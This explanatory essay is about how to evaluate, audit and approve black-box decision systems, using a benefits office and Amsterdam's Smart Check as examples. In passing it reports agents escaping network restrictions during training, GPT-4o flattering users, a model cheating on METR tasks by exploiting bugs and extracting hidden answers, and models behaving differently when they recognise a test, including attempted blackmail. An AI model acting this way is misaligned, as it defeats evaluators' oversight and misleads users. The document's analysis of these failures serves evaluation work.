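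In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, which train the most capable new models. Approval at release can come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

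Before training, the developer has no test results for the new model. The argument for approval has to rely on results from earlier models and on evidence about the surroundings, such as whether the training environment is cut off from the internet and whether someone will notice if it isn't. Results from earlier models are weak evidence if the run is meant to produce a more capable model.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a stricter way to get from evidence to a decision. The name is short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. The approver considers the whole system, including its permissions, safeguards and human reviewers, and records for each important claim whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or leaves it unresolved. The decision then has one of five outcomes:

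| Outcome | What it means | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Use the system within stated limits until the approval expires | The forest selects files until 31 December |
| Restrict | Use it only under explicit conditions while evidence is incomplete | The forest selects files, but the payment system blocks any stop to payments until an investigator has decided |
| Escalate | Pass the decision to someone with more authority | The head of claims asks the ministry whether a score may delay a payment |
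| Remediate | Fix a fault and retest before extending use | The office corrects unreliable verdicts in the archive and retrains |
| Stop | Suspend or retire the system | Officials pick files by hand again |

Eight rules limit when an approver may choose "deploy" or "restrict". For example, the approver may not deploy a system while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Suppose a family could lose its home if it didn't receive a month's payment, and the office doesn't know how often the forest's mistakes would lead to this. Using the forest on only 10% of applications would put fewer families at risk, but it would not satisfy the rules because each of those families would still face the same risk. The office would need a safeguard outside the model to keep payments going, and evidence that the safeguard works.

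In Srivastava's method, a change also invalidates only the evidence it affects. If the office retrains the forest, the forest's old test results no longer count, but a test of the payment system remains valid if it did not depend on the forest. The method does not yet account for many small changes adding up, which is also the weak point of the office's January plan.

The main objection to all such procedures is that a complete record can describe an unsafe system. Srivastava concedes this, saying that the rules "check a record, not the world". If past investigators biased the archive by scrutinizing people who had moved more closely than others, a forest tested on files from that archive will seem accurate for those people, because the verdicts used to check it have the same bias. The office could fix its pass mark beforehand, bring in an independent tester and name an approver who has no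 stake in the result, and it would still approve a forest that singles out honest people. Someone has to question the test itself, for instance by having investigators examine a random sample of files equally thoroughly.

Srivastava doesn't claim that R-BED improves decisions. His worked example, an AI agent that handles refunds, is synthetic, and he lists seven hypotheses for others to test. But a record does show afterwards which assumption was wrong and who accepted it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this makes the approver answerable, but that the approver is accountable only if the answer can lead to a correction or a sanction. They also suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. If the head of claims has approved 40 versions of the forest and no objection has changed any of them, the office should find out whether anyone is free to object.

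## Why control of a black box rests on evaluation

The head of claims can approve the three written rules by reading them, but has to approve the forest on the strength of a test report. The reason is a short argument:

1. The system owner answers for what the system does.
2. The owner of a black box cannot read its decision logic, or edit it with a predictable result.
3. The owner can still choose inputs and see what the system does with them.
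4. The owner's control therefore depends on tests and on someone's judgement of the results.

### Objections to the argument

An office that rents a language model is responsible for choosing to use it on its applicants, and it can stop if it cannot find out how the model behaves. The argument here depends only on that responsibility. The office might say that it should not answer for faults only the supplier could have prevented, and this may be a good defence when a court divides the blame. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how responsibility for such systems is spread over model developers, platform companies and the organisations that use them, each with only partial control.

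An owner who can still choose a system does not have to buy a black box. A points score, whose logic the owner can read, might pick out irregular claims about as well as the forest. An owner who already depends on a black box has fewer options. Researchers are learning to read parts of what happens inside larger models, but reading part of a model cannot establish that the model never uses nationality.

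The strongest objection is that written rules need testing too. A neutral rule about months out of work can disadvantage women who took maternity leave. The benefits office had to run last year's files through the rule to find the 140 referrals that were due to parental leave.

Owners test both white boxes and black boxes, but for different purposes. The office tests its rules to learn how they affect people. When it finds the 140 files, it already knows the cause and can predict the effect of adding an exception. It tests the forest because it doesn't yet know how the forest treats parents. If the result is bad, the office still has to find out why, usually with more tests.

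An owner who can't read the model can still examine its training data as well as its behaviour, and can set limits that hold whatever the model computes, such as a cap of 25 referrals a day. The office can enforce this cap without testing the forest. But the cap doesn't determine which 25 people the forest picks, so the office still has to test how it chooses them.

### From reading to sampling

*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), a survey of how researchers measure AI systems, describes the same shift across the whole field. Researchers can assess a system's performance by analysing its code (white-box evaluation) or by observing what it does (black-box evaluation). Hernández-Orallo argued that white-box evaluation becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex and unpredictable, so researchers turn to black-box evaluation.

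The evaluator can then usually claim less. Someone who understands the code can often work out the worst case, whereas someone who only observes behaviour normally reports an average:

average performance = Σ p(μ) × R(μ)

Here R(μ) is how well the system does on problem μ, and p(μ) is the probability of meeting that problem.

The office can find the worst case for the three rules by checking eight combinations. The forest uses 15 fields. If each had only ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁵ possible applications. A computer that scored a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all, so the office has to test a sample.

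### What a clean test proves

Suppose the office is considering a language model that recommends which applications to refuse. A failure is a recommendation to refuse someone who is plainly entitled to the benefit. The office tests the model on n applications drawn at random and finds no failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean series only 5% of the time:

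(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore be zero, but it could also still be 0.1%, which would mean ten wrongful recommendations a year in an office with 10,000 annual applications. The table includes some other results. For example, a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

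| Tests | Failures found | Failure rate could be as high as | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

Thirty thousand tests are three years' worth of applications. Somebody also has to establish the right answer for each one. At half an hour per file, that takes 15,000 hours, or about nine years of one official's working time.

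The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the office makes its 3,000 tests by writing ten versions of each of 300 applications, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, the office has effectively run 300 tests and the bound is 1%. The bound also assumes that the marker notices every failure. If the marker recognises only 60% of wrongful refusals, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%.

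The bound also applies to all applications together, so it can hide a higher failure rate in one group. Suppose 120 of the 3,000 test files came from people who had taken parental leave. For them the bound is 3/120, or 2.5%. The office receives about 400 such applications a year, and 2.5% of 400 is ten, so the test does not rule out that all of the ten failures fall on these applicants.

### When conditions change, or the model fits the test

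The tests must also resemble the applications that the office will receive later. In Hernández-Orallo's formula, the probabilities p(μ) have to stay the same.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test files came from people who had just lost a factory job. Even if the test found no failures among them, the failure rate for this group could still be about 10%. That matters little while they make up 1% of applicants. But if a large employer closes, their share might rise to 20%, or 2,000 people a year. There could then be about 200 failures a year in this group without contradicting the old test result, even though the model has not changed.

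Reusing a test to choose among versions of a model also makes its results less reliable. Suppose the office trains 20 versions, each of which fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time, and runs them all on the same 3,000 files. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of showing no failures. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one version shows none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The office would probably release that version and believe it had met the 0.1% limit. It should have kept a separate set of files to use once, on the version it had chosen.

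Similarly, Hernández-Orallo noticed that when researchers choose the problems on which to evaluate their own method, an apparent average may be closer to a best case.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 had passed its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it.

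Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh favourable figures against a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

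The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial probably caused the problem in combination. One of them was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so it partly measured what the training had increased. Testing with ten times as many users would only have measured their approval more precisely. The formula 3/n has the same limitation, because it bounds only the rate of the kind of failure that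 someone is counting.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the A/B figures look good. The promise may be more useful than the tests, since the next problem will probably be one that nobody has written a test for.

### Faults in the test itself

A test can grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half to compare their models. The model is given a bug description and the surrounding code, and it passes if its fix passes hidden tests. The set was already a cleaned-up version of an older one, and three experts had checked each problem.

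OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected corrections that worked. The percentage applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

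The audit also found that memorization made scores too high. The problems come from public code, which companies use to train their models. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original correction or details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2, given a short hint, wrote out one official correction exactly. Nobody can assume that this error cancels out the effect of the faulty problems, which made scores too low.

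OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, which it also audited later in the year. The best score on the set's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the problems broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the hidden tests let incomplete fixes pass.

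The benefits office could easily have both faults in its own archive. A past investigator's verdict may be wrong, in which case a correct prediction by the forest is counted as an error. And someone who applied two years running may appear in both the training and test files, so the forest is tested on a case it was in effect trained on.

### Models that cheat

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran into a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating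 by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

The result depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

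Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest of the three figures is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. More runs would not resolve the uncertainty, because the evaluators are undecided about what to count.

Although its own test had failed, METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

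### Models that recognise a test

A forest gives the same score to the same 15 input numbers, whether they come from a test or a real application. A language model takes text as input, and that text may show that the model is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. They report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

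These figures show what a model can do when someone asks it. It is less clear whether models act on the difference without being asked. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a 2026 paper, cites two studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. That link may not be causal, since a crudely harmful request both looks artificial and deserves a refusal. Experiments that change a model's internal representation of being tested and then observe different behaviour provide better evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025 with harmful requests. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had removed the internal directions for words such as "fake".

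By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect probably varies between models and between kinds of test, and an owner can't look up how strong it is in their own case.

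According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the organisation judged the results would be unreliable.

For the benefits office, 3,000 clean tests would then put an upper limit only on the model's failure rate under test. The office could narrow the gap between testing and ordinary work by using real letters in their usual format, which would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But a perfect result would still be ambiguous. METR took some comfort in how easy Sol's misbehaviour was to see, and says it might worry more about a successor that showed much less, because that model might have learned to hide it. In METR's view, finding out whether it had would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

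### What more access adds

How much an evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, named for the auditor's permissions, not for how readable the model is.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets and attacks devised by trial and error |
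| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, but not to copy the model | Guided attacks, study of the internal numbers, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The complete model | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to its origin and testing what the developer did not |

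The difference between black-box and white-box access is clearest for rare failures. Suppose a certain combination of words makes a model recommend refusing an application regardless of the facts, and one application in a million contains it. By the same arithmetic as before, an auditor would have to test about three million random applications to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would shift the output. A search guided by gradients moves towards a failure much faster than random testing does, though it may not find one.

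An auditor with only query access also can't see how a system is put together. If a supplier has placed a filter in front of a badly behaved model, the auditor can test only the two combined and can't tell how much of the system's good behavior depends on the filter. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't. Access to the training data would let an auditor check for the kind of contamination found in SWE-bench. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

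Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access, for several practical reasons. The system's outputs are conclusive evidence of what it does, while a design document is not. The developer need not reveal its code or data. An audit based on queries still works after the developer has retrained the model or changed its design, and it is cheap enough to repeat. The auditor can also test cases that have not yet occurred.

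Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots. Outputs alone don't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and someone seeking redress in court may need to know both. Casper and colleagues still want auditors to send queries. The two papers differ mainly on whether the benefits of deep access outweigh its drawbacks. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because auditors who must examine many systems can't tailor their methods to each one. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access to systems that deserve more scrutiny. An office could follow Cen and Alur's advice when auditing a tool that sorts its post, but should follow Casper and colleagues' advice when auditing one that stops payments.

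### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The starting assumption then works like a legal presumption, and the choice of assumption can determine the outcome.

Suppose the limit on wrongful refusals is 0.1%, a model's true rate is 1%, and an auditor runs 100 tests. Even if the model passes all of them, the tests only put an upper bound of 3% on its rate. If the office has to prove that the model meets the limit, it can't do so with these tests, and the model stays out of use.

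If critics have to prove that the model exceeds the limit, they need at least two failures among the 100 tests. One is not enough, because a model exactly at the limit would produce one or more failures in 9.5% of audits, which is above the usual 5% standard. It would produce two or more in less than 0.5%. The bad model produces two or more failures in only about 26% of audits. In the other 74% it stays in use, though it would have been kept out on the same evidence if it had been presumed to exceed the limit until proven otherwise.

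The right presumption depends on how a wrongful refusal affects the person refused and on what the office loses by waiting, so statistics cannot settle the question.

### Judging the results

Evaluation can establish that a model makes at most ten mistakes a year of a given kind. Assessment is the judgement of whether ten are acceptable. The head of claims might accept them if each mistake means that an honest applicant waits two weeks for an investigator, but should stop the project, or at least add a safeguard, if each means that a family can't pay its rent.

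Several laws require organisations to make such a judgement through an impact assessment. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation must do this before any high-risk processing, and again when the risk changes. It must describe what it will do with people's data and why, the risks to their rights and freedoms, and how it will reduce those risks. Canadian federal institutions answer a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. The questionnaire had 51 questions about risks and 34 about ways to reduce them when Cen and Alur described it in 2024.

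New York City takes a narrower approach to automated hiring tools, which is closer to evaluation. Each year, an independent auditor has to measure whether a tool's results differ between protected groups, and the employer publishes a summary. An employer could publish these figures without anyone having asked whether the tool should screen applicants at all. With a questionnaire about risks, the problem is that an official could complete it without having measured any of them. Canada tries to prevent this by also requiring tests for bias and unfair effects.

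Banks have the longest-established routine for joining the two, which they call model validation. For 15 years the main American text on it was a supervisory letter of April 2011 known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, so references to SR 11-7 as current guidance are out of date. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators divide validation into three parts, which would look like this for the forest:

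- **Conceptual soundness**: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. The office would ask why a recent move should count as a sign of irregularity. Where the theory is hard to examine, the regulators suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models, such as a points score.
- **Outcomes analysis**: whether the outputs match what later happened. The office would compare the forest's referrals with what the investigators found.
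- **Ongoing monitoring**: whether the model still performs as expected when clients, data or circumstances have changed, as they would after a factory closure.

How thorough all this should be depends on the model's materiality, meaning what the bank uses its output for and how much depends on it. The regulators warn that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if someone misuses it. They also call for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it corrected. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had the expertise, but their doubts did not carry enough weight to delay the release.

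The revised guidance has two large gaps. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software, so a bank's equivalent of Robodebt's income averaging, which was simple arithmetic, would escape validation. This exclusion fits the view that people can check written rules by reading them. The regulators also excluded generative and agentic AI, including the models that can recognise a test, because they considered it too new and fast-changing, and told banks to decide for themselves what controls such systems need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a request for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

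The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

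## Decisions before release

Before the benefits office has any test results, it has to decide whether a machine should select files at all, what the machine should predict, what type of model to use and which past cases to train it on. The type of model has the most lasting effect, because it determines how much of the system the office can ever read.

### Whether to automate, and for what purpose

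In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) place the decision whether to build a system before every technical choice, and accept that the best solution may involve no technology. An owner can make this decision without understanding any model, so it has the same control whether the system would be a random forest or a set of written rules. But few people usually take part in the decision. Bachmann and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say at each stage of development, if necessary through organisations with enough expertise to represent them.

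The purpose also determines which data the office needs. It could look for people it pays too much or for people it pays too little. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but never apply. An archive of investigated applications would be of little use for this, because it covers only people who applied.

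### What the model should predict

An official who writes a rule can name what the office is looking for, such as an applicant's undeclared income. A training procedure instead needs a target, which is a column in the archive that records how each past case turned out. The archive may hold only a rough substitute for what the owner wants to know.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the model picked, and removing the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%. The team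 then worked with the supplier on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut one measure of the bias by 84%.

This change did not require reading the model's logic, so an owner that trains its own black box can strongly influence it by choosing the target.

The benefits office trains the forest to predict the investigators' verdict "irregular". Suppose that 3,200 of the 8,000 past cases received this verdict, 2,400 of them for nothing worse than a missing document or a wrong date. The forest would then mostly learn to recognise people who struggle with forms. The office could count a case as irregular only if the applicant stood to receive at least 500 euros too much, but the forest would then have 800 irregular cases to learn from instead of 3,200.

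### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, described the project with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate. In 86% of pairs made up of one patient who had died and one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who had died. Logistic regression did so in 77% of pairs.

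A less accurate program in the same project produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma raises it. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because they got intensive care.

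The neural network had learned from the same records and very probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression over the more accurate network.

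Testing the models on held-back records would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also tended to survive, so a low predicted risk would have counted as correct. The models predicted who would die after the usual treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without that treatment. People noticed the problem because they could read the rule.

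For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It adds up points:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for some pairs of fields

Each f is a curve that gives the points for every value of one field, such as age, and anyone can print and inspect it. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the total score into a risk of death. This model ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest on the same records, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. It learned the asthma pattern again and also assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason.

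In this case, a doctor could edit the model. Suppose a patient with asthma has a score of −2.2, which includes −0.5 for the asthma and corresponds to a 10% risk. Setting the asthma points to zero raises the score to −1.7 and the risk to 15%, and setting them to +0.5 raises the risk to 23%. Neither edit changes the scores of patients without asthma. Removing a column from the benefits office's forest, by contrast, changed the results of people who had never moved.

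The doctor has to estimate the right number of points from medical knowledge, because the records contain too few patients with asthma whom a hospital sent home. The doctor should also check the curves for related fields, such as wheezing, which may contain part of the same pattern.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her first objection was that explanations produced after the fact, such as LIME's, must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive a false reason, and the explanation doesn't show which ones.

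Rudin also worried about input errors. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, can draw on more than 130 entries. Someone may mistype one, and neither the defendant nor the judge can see how it changed the score. With a published points score, the defendant could add up the points and find the mistake.

According to Rudin, an owner who accepts these drawbacks usually doesn't get much better predictions in return when the data consist of meaningful fields in a table. Her group's software found three rules that predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Her explanation is that very many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and a set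 this large is likely to include a simple one. This is a good reason for the office to search for a simple model, although it may not find one for its own files.

She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The benefits office could do this in a few days.

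In the same year, the ethicist Alex John London argued instead that reliable, carefully validated results matter more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work. But validation has to involve more than testing on old records, because the pneumonia network was accurate on those despite its fault. A clinical trial in which the network decided who went home could have revealed the fault, but some patients with asthma might have died during the trial.

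### How much accuracy a readable model costs

In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which are sums of curves like Caruana's, with seven other common methods on 20 tabular data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Complexity may add very little accuracy when the outcome is hard to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues asked 160 teams to predict outcomes such as eviction or a child's school grades from thousands of facts about some 4,000 families. Even the best predictions, reported in 2020, were poor and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

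Developers have kept improving black boxes as well. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It beat the strongest earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows, about the size of the office's archive. A comparison with older black boxes may therefore understate what an owner gives up by choosing a readable model.

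Suppose the office trains both kinds of model on its own files, and the forest finds 600 irregular claims among 1,000 referrals a year while a points score finds 585. The office would be choosing between finding 15 more irregular claims a year and having a readable reason for investigating each of the 1,000 people. Most owners who have to justify their decisions should choose the points score. The choice would be much harder if the difference were 150 claims.

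### Letters and photographs

Rudin's argument is weaker when the input is text or a photograph. A single pixel has no fixed meaning that a model could score, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rystrøm and colleagues say that black boxes make up for their lack of transparency by performing better on such material. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network's five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the best competing entry.

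In 2019, Rudin and her colleagues tried to make image models more readable with a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones. The network shows a person which parts it matched. But nobody can read how it computes the similarity, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it could match parts that look nothing alike to a person.

An owner can also limit the black box to reading the material and leave the decision to a rule. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) trained models that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. In the benefits office, a language model could read Mrs Holt's letter and enter "parental leave" as the reason for the gap in her work record, and a written rule could then exempt her. The language model might misread some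 letters, and the office would lose any information it has no field for. But an official could check the entry against the letter in a few seconds.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a readable model for a task much like that of the benefits office, and the model still treated groups unequally. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

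Amsterdam wanted a model to do the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their files. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city was less interested in catching fraudsters than in keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay back the excess.

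The Participation Council, a group of 15 advisers that included benefit recipients, rejected this purpose. It wrote in March 2022 that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city dropped some fields, including age, but continued the project. Other advisers, including the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the plan. The Pulitzer Center reports that elected city councillors did not hear of the project until March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years.

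The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a later version of Caruana's sum of curves. The model used 15 fields, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city gave the model to journalists, who could make up an applicant and see the model's score.

The training data were a weaker point. The city used 3,400 past investigations and a target, "investigation-worthy", that it admitted was open to interpretation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, in an account of its own tests titled *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, adds that more than half of the training cases had this label. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population.

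A model trained on people already under suspicion will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Smart Check flagged everyone above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications deserve an investigation, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Correcting for this difference multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.93, giving 0.096 to 1, so an ordinary applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation.

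### Bias tests and reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged files, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was fair depended on the question:

| Question about the first model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did it flag? | 53% | 35% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 18% | 14% |
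| What share of those with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 44% | 26% |
| What share of those it flagged did it flag wrongly? | 33% | 40% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As Lighthouse Reports explain, reducing the gap on one measure will widen it on another if investigations are justified more often in one group than in the other. An owner can't work out which measure to choose by reading the model's curves.

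The largest gap was between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, with the latter almost twice as likely to face a wrongful flag. The city tried to correct this by giving past cases different weights in training. A standard formula for this, published by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders in 2012, is:

weight = (share of group × share of label) / share of cases with both

Suppose an archive has 100 cases, half of which deserved an investigation: 24 of the 60 with Western applicants and 26 of the 40 with non-Western applicants. Each of the 26 non-Western cases that deserved an investigation gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.26 = 0.77, and each of the 24 Western ones gets 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.24 = 1.25. Among the cases that did not deserve an investigation, non-Western ones get 1.43 and Western ones 0.83. In the weighted archive, half of each group deserves an investigation, so the training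 procedure no longer finds a link between nationality and the label.

In Amsterdam, reweighting made the share of wrongful flags almost equal for the two groups. But it also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city did not check for because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children. The city might have expected problems, because the researcher in a study completed there in October 2020 concluded that fairness formulas don't always deliver what they promise, and that much depends on the quality of the original data. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office, CBS, describes the study.

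### The pilot and the decision to stop

Before it had the pilot's results, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, that the model could judge applications better than its staff. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. An employee checked each flagged file before anyone investigated it, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

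The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding files that warranted investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged more men and more non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports think a higher threshold could have solved the excess of referrals, but they found the reversal in who was wrongly flagged harder to explain.

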